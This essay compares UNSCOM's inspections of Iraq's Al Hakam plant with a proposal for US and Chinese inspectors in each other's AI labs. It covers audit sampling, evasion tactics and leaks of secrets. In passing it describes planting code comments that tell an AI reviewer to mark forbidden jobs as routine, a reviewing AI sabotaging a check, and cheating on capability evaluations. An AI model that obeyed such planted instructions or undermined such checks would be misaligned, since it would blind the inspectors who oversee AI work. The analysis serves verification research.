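The details came out after the 2003 invasion, when the American-led Iraq Survey Group interviewed the scientists. The group's *Biological Warfare* (2004) describes how the staff prepared for UNSCOM's first visit in September 1991. They disinfected the equipment and drains, and destroyed or hid documents. The scientists had to sign a promise not to tell UN inspectors about making germ weapons, on pain of execution.

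Al Hakam would now officially make animal feed from microbes and a pesticide from Bt, an insect-killing relative of the anthrax bacterium. One of the scientists later called this a "100% cover story". Its obvious weakness was that the plant could make only kilograms of feed, while Iraq had estimated in its own study that the country needed 70 tonnes a year. So between 1992 and 1994, while UNSCOM was inspecting the country, Iraq installed bigger tanks and expanded the plant's water and electricity supply.

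The plant also made about 40 tonnes of pesticide powder a year, so visitors saw a real product. Iraq's former chief anthrax technician estimated that the pesticide line could have switched to making anthrax in a week if it had a dangerous strain. The Iraq Survey Group found no proof that the plant made anthrax after 1991, but believed Iraq was keeping the staff and equipment together for later use.

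### What the specialists noticed

*The inspections maze*, a Christian Science Monitor article, gives several inspectors' descriptions of Al Hakam. The site had guard towers, a high barbed-wire fence and buildings set unusually far apart, as if to contain a leak. Inspectors saw only three chickens. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, thought the tanks, which held 2,000 to 5,000 litres, were far too small for making animal feed. He said commercial producers scoffed at anything under 100,000 litres.

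One team examined the pesticide under an electron microscope. The bacteria lacked the crystals that kill insects. The particles were also so fine that they would drift a long way on the wind, which is a fault in a pesticide but useful in a weapon.

UNSCOM's six-monthly report to the Security Council in April 1995 (*Note by the Secretary-General*, 1995) describes further signs that only a specialist would recognise. The animal house had high-grade filters on its incoming and outgoing air, which made sense for experiments with infectious germs but not for feeding animals. Iraq said the filters stopped animal diseases from spreading. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of a laboratory building, Iraq said that page was missing. It had also lied on an import form for a tank, naming another site as the destination.

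None of this was proof, because a poor country under sanctions might well build a feed plant out of whatever tanks it could find. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare*, a chronology by Guthrie and Perry Robinson (2007), summarises an account by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official. According to Trevan, the internal report of an April 1994 inspection concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, which infuriated some members of the inspection team.

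The experts were still divided in February 1995. French and Russian inspectors argued that nobody would make anthrax without strong ventilation to protect the workers. The Americans and British thought Iraq had left it out on purpose to avoid giving itself away. That argument is hard to test by looking at the building, because its supporters would have counted either the presence or the absence of ventilation as evidence of a weapons plant. The inspectors found better evidence in export records, which showed that Iraq had ordered a powerful ventilator. By questioning Iraqi staff about project code names, they established that it was meant for Al Hakam and that Iraq had never installed it.

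UNSCOM also had staff living in Iraq by then. A biological team worked out of Baghdad from December 1994, usually visiting sites without notice. Sixteen of UNSCOM's cameras were at Al Hakam by April 1995, and the team inspected the plant more than 20 times in the next six months. Iraq had stopped making anthrax there in 1991 at the latest. The cameras and visits could show what the plant was doing in 1995, but the main question was what it had done in 1990.

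### Seventeen missing tonnes

Growth medium is the food laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but a weapons programme needs tonnes. In autumn 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried to account for all the medium Iraq had acquired. That December it wrote to several governments to ask about sales to Iraq. JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* reports that Israel supplied documents on 10 tons sold by Oxoid, a British company.

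UNSCOM set out the sum in its April 1995 report:

- In 1988 a single Iraqi purchasing office imported nearly 39 tonnes.
- Inspectors had found about 22 tonnes of it, still in store.
- That left about 17 tonnes missing.
- By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 0.2 tonnes a year.

The medium imported in 1988 would have lasted the hospitals almost 200 years, but its maker guaranteed it for only four or five. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals buy it in packets of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened.

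Iraq said that the order was a one-off mistake, that it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed them and all the paperwork after the war. But only months after the purchasing office bought 2¼ tonnes of two kinds of medium, the health ministry bought a few kilograms of the same kinds. Iraq also produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

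UNSCOM learned from suppliers' records how much growth medium Iraq had imported, and its own staff in Iraq found how much was left unused. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* summarises a paper by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran the biological monitoring. Her team found the unused medium at several of the sites it monitored. She puts the total imports at 42 tonnes and the missing amount at 20. An observer who counts a cluster's chips and subtracts the computing used for declared work uses the same method.

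The sum proved that Iraq's story was false, but not that Iraq had made weapons. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported only a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the material for weapons.

### Two admissions in seven weeks

Iraq's account changed quickly that summer, and UNSCOM recorded the changes in its October report, published in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

| Date in 1995 | What Iraq admitted | What had changed |
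|---|---|---|
| March | Defensive research by ten people | Nothing yet |
| 1 July | Large-scale production of two agents at Al Hakam, but no filled weapons | UNSCOM had challenged Iraq over the growth medium, and biology was the main obstacle to ending sanctions |
| 17 August | More agents, more sites, and 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with them | Hussein Kamel had left Iraq ten days earlier |

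Iraq made its first admission in large part because of sanctions. In May, its deputy prime minister had offered to deal with the biological question if the prospects for ending them looked good. UNSCOM had a strong case on the growth medium, but it also had influence over whether sanctions would be lifted, and Iraq badly wanted them lifted.

The July account was still false. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for the germs it produced and the medium it used so they would account for the missing tonnes. Any host that knows the total an inspector is working from can invent a story to fit it.

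Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, left for Jordan on 7 August 1995. Iraq probably assumed that he would talk. It invited UNSCOM's chairman back, blamed Kamel for hiding everything, and gave a much fuller account. On 20 August UNSCOM also collected a large cache of documents. The chairman met Kamel only on the way home from Iraq, so Iraq had made its biggest admission before UNSCOM heard from him.

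In the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Arrests Expert in Germ Warfare Program*, former inspector David Kay calls Kamel's defection the single biggest breakthrough on Iraq's biological weapons. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kamel confirmed what inspectors had found at Al Hakam but told them nothing new about the site.

By October Iraq had declared at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, a paralysing poison, along with 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, which causes liver cancer. Iraq said it had put more than half of each into weapons and had destroyed everything in 1991. It also said that the order had been oral and that nobody could remember the date. In December UNSCOM told the UN Security Council (1995) that without firm figures for what Iraq had made and destroyed, it could not say that no weapons were left. UNSCOM supervised the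 demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

### After the inspectors left

UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq in December 1998. Kraatz-Wadsack credits the monitoring with deterring Iraq from restarting its biological weapons programme, and says nobody has found evidence of banned biological work during the monitoring years. She is judging her own system, but the Iraq Survey Group also found no sign of a military biological weapons programme after 1996. The Group thought Iraq had given up its old programme mainly to escape sanctions. It also learned that Iraq's intelligence service had run laboratories around Baghdad that UN inspectors never knew about. A team working for the service had tested poisons on people, probably for use in assassinations.

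American estimates went the other way. A presidential commission reviewed them in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq. In 1997 the intelligence agencies thought Iraq was hiding parts of its old programme and would wait to restart production. By 1999 they judged that it was "revitalizing" the programme. In October 2002 they stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and that most parts of the programme were bigger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. The commission concluded that these and the other main claims "were all wrong".

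Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who described weapons factories on trucks. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, he appeared when spy agencies were desperate for new sources because the inspectors had left Iraq. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the CIA had none. He had made up his claims, and two suspicious trailers that soldiers found after the invasion turned out to be for making hydrogen.

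Analysts also misread Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes were the same size and metal as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story, so they took evidence against their theory as support for it. The inspectors who argued over Al Hakam's missing ventilation had come close to making the same mistake, but they could trace the ventilator and question the people who ordered it.

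The inspectors' absence only partly explains the agencies' mistake. The commission mainly blamed the agencies for failing to check their sources and for turning a reasonable suspicion into a presumption. Inspectors were back in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the war, and the agencies still didn't change their view. Iraq had lied for so long that its denials weren't believed even when they were true.

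The agencies had also badly underestimated Iraq's programme. Before the Gulf War, when there were no UN inspectors in the country, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of germ agents. It later declared about 30,000 litres.

### Who could play these parts for an AI lab

Expert visits to Al Hakam helped UNSCOM work out what to ask, but to get answers it needed information from suppliers and the threat that an insider would talk. An observer in an AI lab would probably need the same help, because most suspicious projects there would also have an innocent explanation.

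A lab's nearest equivalent to growth medium may be the training material it buys from outside firms, such as practice tasks and examples written by experts. Suppose a company says it bought biology questions only to test whether its model is dangerous. A test might need a few hundred questions, so invoices for 50,000 would suggest that the company was training the model on them, though perhaps to teach it to refuse such questions.

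Supplier records become less useful once the host can make the material itself. After 1991 an Iraqi researcher developed a cheap growth medium from food and farm waste, which Iraq did not have to import. AI models already generate much of the material that companies train on, and there are no invoices for it.

The suppliers' location also matters. Iraq bought its growth medium abroad, from countries whose governments could look up the sales. A Chinese observer at an American lab would need records from mostly American firms, which would have no obligation to share them. An American observer at a Chinese lab could more easily get records of imported chips, but not of data bought in China. A treaty would have to give inspectors a right to see suppliers' records as well as the lab's.

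A research director who approved the projects and knew their real purpose could tell an observer the most, while an engineer might know only that the job involved biology questions. Kamel could speak because he had left Iraq. Scientists who stayed were interviewed with an official in the room, who coughed or gestured if they said too much. Iraq arrested Nasir Hindawi, a leading figure in the germ programme, when he tried to leave the country. AI researchers in the United States face nothing like that, but the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit can keep many people quiet, and a government might treat a researcher who talked to a rival government's observer as a spy.

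Insiders can also lie, as Curveball did, and a resident would be especially valuable for checking their claims. Suppose a former engineer tells a foreign government that a lab trained a forbidden model on a certain cluster in March. With nobody on site, the government can only decide whether to believe it. A resident could ask for the cluster's job records and talk to people who worked there that month. They would need to ask about several clusters and months at once, or the lab might work out who had talked.

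## A proposal to put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's labs

Whole-Lab Inspection, a plan for the United States and China to put inspectors in each other's AI labs, appeared as a guest commentary in AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026. Eight days earlier, over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Each country would probably let inspectors in only if the other did the same. Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war and wanted an end to sanctions, and neither the United States nor China is in that position.

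The AI Frontiers commentary argues that governments could monitor a slowdown deal with China by sending people instead of relying on devices. It is responding to sceptics who think a deal would have to wait for years of research, because neither country would accept monitoring devices that leaked its secrets and China could defeat the existing ones, for example by extracting the secret keys stored in chips.

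American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's frontier labs and data centres alongside the staff, whom they could question. They could read company messages, work logs, code and live data on what the chips are doing, but couldn't run or change anything. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security does. By comparison, none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack.

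According to AI Frontiers, this would be easy to set up because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of their experiments.

### What the inspectors would check

| Rule | How inspectors would check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No unapproved training runs | Compare the compute log with the approved list and question staff | Undeclared sites |
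| No AI research by AI systems on their own | Audit the jobs that use the most compute, and track how long agents work alone and how much compute they get | Deciding whether a person is really in charge |
| Limits on post-training | Test the model before and after, and see which skills the training data targets | A model can do better than its test scores suggest |
| Some data centres only run finished models | Inspect the equipment | Generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks much the same |
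| Working kill switches | Watch a test | Copies of the model elsewhere |

The most important of these, according to AI Frontiers, is the ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, because AI could otherwise improve itself faster than people can oversee it. Agents would also have to leave some decisions to people, such as starting a training run or approving a new deployment.

Suppose an agent needed a person's approval to work for more than eight hours. The log would show who gave each approval and when. If one engineer approved 400 sessions in a minute, an inspector could ask what was in them, and the engineer would probably struggle to answer. If the engineer spread the same 400 approvals over a day, the log would look normal, but someone sitting nearby might notice that the engineer never opened the files.

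Post-training is further training after a model's main run that teaches it skills such as writing code or following instructions. The AI Frontiers proposal would allow it to continue in approved areas, including medicine and making models harder to trick, provided that the model's general abilities didn't jump. Enforcing that condition would require measuring gains in ability precisely. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, which is far too wide a range to enforce a limit of, say, a 20% gain. A company could also make the gain look small by testing the new model badly.

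The plan expects more of the inspectors than their powers allow. AI Frontiers writes that inspectors could "enforce" limits and "prevent" agents from taking certain actions, but a person with read-only access can't prevent anything. An inspector can report a breach to their government, which would then have to decide whether to complain, retaliate or leave the agreement.

### How many jobs an inspector has to read

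AI Frontiers compares hiding a training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That seems fair for a big run at a declared site, which would take up a large part of the compute log and involve hundreds of people, but it doesn't hold for small experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an earlier finding that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. A job that size uses less than one ten-thousandth of the capacity of a 100,000-chip cluster.

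Inspectors who read only the biggest jobs would miss nearly all of those experiments, so they would need a random sample as well. Suppose a lab's list has 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are forbidden. If the inspectors read n different jobs chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one forbidden job is about

1 − (1 − n/10,000)^20.

Reading 200 jobs gives a 33% chance, reading 1,000 gives 88%, and reading about 1,400 gives 95%. At an hour per job, a team of 30, the size of the American post at Votkinsk, could read 1,000 in a week.

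The 88% figure assumes that inspectors recognise every forbidden job they read. If they recognise only half, it falls to 64%. But a resident team gets more than one chance. If the lab ran 20 forbidden jobs among 10,000 every month and the team read 200 jobs each month, it would have a 91% chance of catching at least one within six months.

However, if the host leaves the 20 jobs off the list, the inspectors cannot catch any of them, no matter how many listed jobs they read. Counting chips would not help much either. Twenty jobs that each used eight chips for four days would take 640 of the 9 million chip-days that a cluster of 100,000 chips provides in a quarter, and nobody could distinguish that from idle time.

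### How much there is to read

The jobs are a small part of what inspectors could open. The table below is a rough estimate for a lab with 5,000 staff, based on guesses about how much each person produces in a day. It assumes that an inspector reads for seven hours a day, at 250 words a minute or 300 lines of code an hour.

| Material | Per employee per day | Whole lab per day | Inspectors needed to read it all |
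|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 messages of 20 words | 5 million words | About 48 |
| Code changes | 200 lines | 1 million lines | About 480 |
| Transcripts of AI agents | 10 sessions of 100,000 words | 5 billion words | About 48,000 |

Screen recordings would add 40,000 hours of video a day. These guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but that wouldn't change the conclusion. A team of 30 could read a bit over half of the messages if it did nothing else, and would see almost none of what the agents did. The agents' transcripts matter most, because the plan is mainly meant to stop agents from doing AI research alone.

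The inspectors would need AI to read for them. AI Frontiers suggests using the company's own agents or "trusted external AIs". METR's investigators used OpenAI's model this way last summer and it worked, though the model made mistakes. Since neither country would trust the other's model, perhaps both could examine an openly available one and run it on a machine that never leaves the building.

Even a neutral model could be fooled. For example, an engineer could plant a comment in the code with instructions for any AI reader to classify the job as routine. Scher lists this among the unsolved problems of AI code review, along with the risk that the reviewing AI sabotages the check and the difficulty of proving to inspectors that the review happens every time it should.

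### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart made a more cautious version of the same argument in 2024. They argued that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. They thought chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away. Until then, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection also need no new technology, and they thought both could start within a year.

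They didn't think access could replace everything. They wrote that most of the mechanisms they studied first needed years of research, and they judged it difficult to verify that a known data centre was not doing a large training run. They expected a cheating state to spend billions of dollars, so they wanted safeguards that would make a forbidden run take, for instance, 100 times as long. They also assumed that governments worldwide would care about AI as much as the United States cared about terrorism after 11 September 2001.

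One item on their list is an AI system that reads sensitive material and reports only a harmless conclusion. They estimated it was one to four years away, partly because models were too easy to trick. Two years later, models read far better but are not obviously much harder to trick. If inspectors can't cover a lab without such a system, Whole-Lab Inspection does need at least one technology that nobody has shown to work against a hostile host.

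*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, including some with existing hardware, but that others need major investment in equipment. It expects that checking compliance with rules on AI work in data centres could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

AI Frontiers is probably right that inspectors could start work soon and learn a lot. It also makes the more modest claim that inspections could provide years to develop better tools. But it offers little support for its claim that inspectors could "robustly" verify detailed bans. The rules it treats as most important concern small jobs and the conduct of agents, which are harder to verify than large runs at declared sites.

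### Ways round the inspectors

Wasil and colleagues list ways to defeat each kind of inspection. In a data centre, the host can hide unauthorised hardware or falsify the logs. At a developer, it can conceal code or research results, or finish the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Because a country has to consent to each inspection, it may have time to remove evidence beforehand, unless a permanent team is already in place.

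A lab could easily hide code by keeping a project on a server that the inspectors' accounts don't show. Wasil and colleagues would look to whistleblowers to direct inspectors to the right teams and systems. Baker and colleagues have the more practical idea of interviewing employees and asking each one to check the company's declarations against what they know. An engineer who had worked on the hidden project would see that the declarations left it out. Baker and colleagues would make every interview the same length, so that a long one doesn't reveal who talked.

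Moving the work to another organisation is harder to deal with. Three researchers could leave a lab for an obscure small company, rent a few dozen chips there or buy access to a public model like any other customer, and do the forbidden experiments. A year later, they could send their former employer a page of instructions. Inspectors in the lab could have read every message and checked every job during that year without finding a violation, because the experiments happened elsewhere.

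Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's declared projects with its financial records, which might show payments to the small company. They note that shell companies can hide such payments. AI Frontiers relies on counting the world's chips, using the records of the few firms that make them. That may be enough to find a large hidden data centre but not a few dozen chips.

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, and offers a partial answer. A hidden group can test ideas on a small cluster, but many ideas that work at small scale fail at a larger one, and inspectors watch the big clusters. If inspectors review the code of every large training run for methods that were neither published nor declared, the group can't easily use its discoveries in those runs. A resident team would be well placed to do this because, after a year in the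 lab, it would know which ideas the researchers had tried. A method that appeared in a large run without any earlier experiments would look odd.

The residents might also notice that three good researchers had left for a company with no product, a possible sign of a secret project. This clue may not last. Scher observes that a secret project currently needs both experts and chips but will need only chips once AI can do the research.

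If one country refused or ended inspections, AI Frontiers says the other could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on its training runs. These threats might persuade a country to accept inspectors, but they would also make the host more nervous about the inspectors, because someone who knows how a cluster works could be very useful to anyone planning sabotage.

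### What a rival would take home

Inspectors could use the plan's full access to study all four kinds of fact about a lab, including its research priorities. But they would learn what the lab will do next from its job queue, planning messages and notes on failed experiments, and a competitor would also learn from these how to do the same work.

An inspector could learn a lab's secrets without copying any files. Suppose a Chinese inspector is checking whether an American lab has broken the ban on autonomous research, and reads a message that explains in two sentences why last month's training run went so well. The inspector now knows the method, and the lab can't undo that. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect.

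AI Frontiers replies that this would change little, because states can steal the secrets anyway. Employees move between labs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company Slack. A government could bribe or coerce insiders, hack the network or hide spyware in equipment before delivery. Scher also doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. Some of the information may not be secret, since leading American and Chinese firms probably already understand most of the industry's general technical measurements, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

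The reply is right that the secrets are already leaking, but inspections would give away more. Thieves get fragments, can't ask anyone to explain them and risk being caught, while inspectors would see everything for years and engineers would have to answer their questions. Knowing the general measurements is also different from knowing which of a hundred ideas worked.

The argument also undermines the case for inspections. If each country could already learn nearly everything about the other's labs by spying, it could verify without inspectors that the other had slowed down. If spying isn't good enough for that, inspectors would learn things that spies don't.

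The harm from a stolen training method also depends on how long the agreement lasts. While both countries stick to the limits, the method is worth less because neither can use it on a large scale. If the agreement collapses, each side keeps what it learned, and the side that was behind gains more. A leading country would therefore have good reason to refuse full access, even if it sincerely wanted a slowdown.

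AI Frontiers points to the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for decades. But they counted finished weapons. The Americans at Votkinsk never went inside the factory, and no treaty allowed them to read the designers' letters.

Employees would be at risk too, because a foreign intelligence service would learn from company messages who was unhappy at work, who was short of money and who had relatives abroad. A Chinese researcher at an American lab might have particular reason to worry. Scher warns more generally that governments could misuse monitoring like this for political repression.

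### Giving inspectors less

A host could offer something between full access and none. The table shows what each arrangement would leave the inspectors able to learn.

| Arrangement | What inspectors could learn | What a rival could take home |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | All four kinds of fact at declared sites | Methods, plans and details about staff |
| Escorted access | Chip counts, and answers from staff whom the host makes available | What the inspectors saw and heard on the route |
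| Full access, with devices kept on site | Nearly as much as with full access | Whatever the inspectors remember |
| Neutral inspectors | Nearly as much as with full access | Their conclusions, unless a state recruits one of them |
| Yes-or-no findings | Whether the lab broke a particular rule | Very little |

Escorts would work better in a data centre than in an office. An inspector can count racks with an escort present, but an engineer would be reluctant to confess something while an escort is listening.

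Keeping devices on site prevents bulk copying. Baker and colleagues describe a simple version, in which an employee shows inspectors documents on a computer that both sides supervise closely. Their rules for whistleblowers would let people describe a suspected violation but not hand over models, data or code outside a protected system. These restrictions protect a model's weights well because nobody can memorise them, but they protect ideas poorly because an inspector can remember them.

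Neutral inspectors, from a country or body that both sides accept, could read everything and report only violations. Scher suggests something similar for searches, which would need a warrant from an international judge appointed with the host's consent. But the inspectors would have to understand frontier AI research, and most people who do have worked, or would like to work, for one of the companies involved. Each government would also have to believe that the other hadn't recruited any of the inspectors, whereas the loyalties of a rival's own inspector are known.

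Inspections protect the host best when they report only a yes or no. Scher describes AI software that would scan a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether something breaks the rules. Of twelve checks on declared companies, he ranks this first and placing human auditors inside them second. MIRI similarly thinks AI could classify what chips are doing, or evaluate models, without leaking sensitive data.

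Some companies are building hardware for this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes claims a lab could prove without revealing its weights or training data, such as that certain chips only run finished models or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo, an engineering firm with an obvious interest in the idea, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s. A partner, Lucid Computing, has set up racks of H100s for a government-funded team to attack, which will publish its failures as well as its successes.

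A yes-or-no system answers only the questions its designers thought of. It could confirm that no job broke rule 4, but it wouldn't reveal that half the safety team had resigned or that the company had begun to design its own chips. That might be enough for a government that only wanted to know whether its rival was keeping a promise, but one that mainly wanted to know its rival's priorities would learn almost nothing.

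### Supervising without living there

Much of what the plan offers inspectors is on a computer, so they could read it from another city. Banking supervision shows how this might work. Supervisors can demand almost any document, sit in on internal meetings and question staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Some American examiners have permanent desks in the banks. British regulators mostly don't, but they still supervise large banks closely.

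The case for continuous supervision is that a regulator learns most when it has the right to ask unexpected questions, constantly gets fresh information, and keeps the same people on a company long enough to understand it. Resident inspectors make sense at a nuclear plant because the danger is in physical equipment such as pipes and pumps. An AI lab is more like a bank, where nearly all the work leaves a digital record. Supervisors might need to be on site only to test a model's internal workings, so that no copy of the model leaves the building.

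Supervisors who spend years on site with a company's staff can come to see things as the company does, and some later take jobs there. Regulators can reduce this risk by rotating supervisors and doing more of the work off site.

The case for monitoring a lab remotely instead of posting inspectors there seems strong when the supervisor is the country's own government, but it is much weaker when the supervisor is a rival state. A live feed of an American lab's messages and code to an office in Beijing would let China store all of it and search it indefinitely, whereas a Chinese inspector reading the same material in a locked room in San Francisco could take home only what they remembered. A host that has to show its records to a rival would probably rather admit resident inspectors than send the records abroad.

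Domestic supervisors can also fine a company or restrict its business, which is why companies answer their questions. A foreign inspector has no such power over the lab. And people can avoid leaving a record by talking in person. Banks forbid staff to discuss work on personal phones, but two traders can still talk privately in the corridor, and a supervisor in another city won't see that they regularly go for walks together.

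Scher considers a milder form of remote supervision, in which companies keep records that inspectors can request. He thinks this would be easier for companies to accept than resident auditors but would give weaker evidence.

### What the two governments have said

Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept the other's inspectors in its AI labs. Their agreements so far cover talks. The leaders discussed AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, and China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the summit. The United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* came out. The paper warned that the talks would be vulnerable to worries about access, verification and security.

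By September both sides had committed to the dialogue, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) describes it as a dialogue on superintelligence. In November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side explained how this would work. The promise would be extremely hard to check, and inspectors in commercial labs wouldn't be able to do it.

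Scholars have gone further than officials. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers (2026) discuss three ways to check AI commitments, based respectively on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and talks with the authorities and the industry.

At least one Chinese expert would rather rely on technology than on visiting inspectors. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong doesn't speak for the government, but if Chinese officials share this view, they may find yes-or-no findings much easier to accept than American inspectors reading a Chinese lab's messages.
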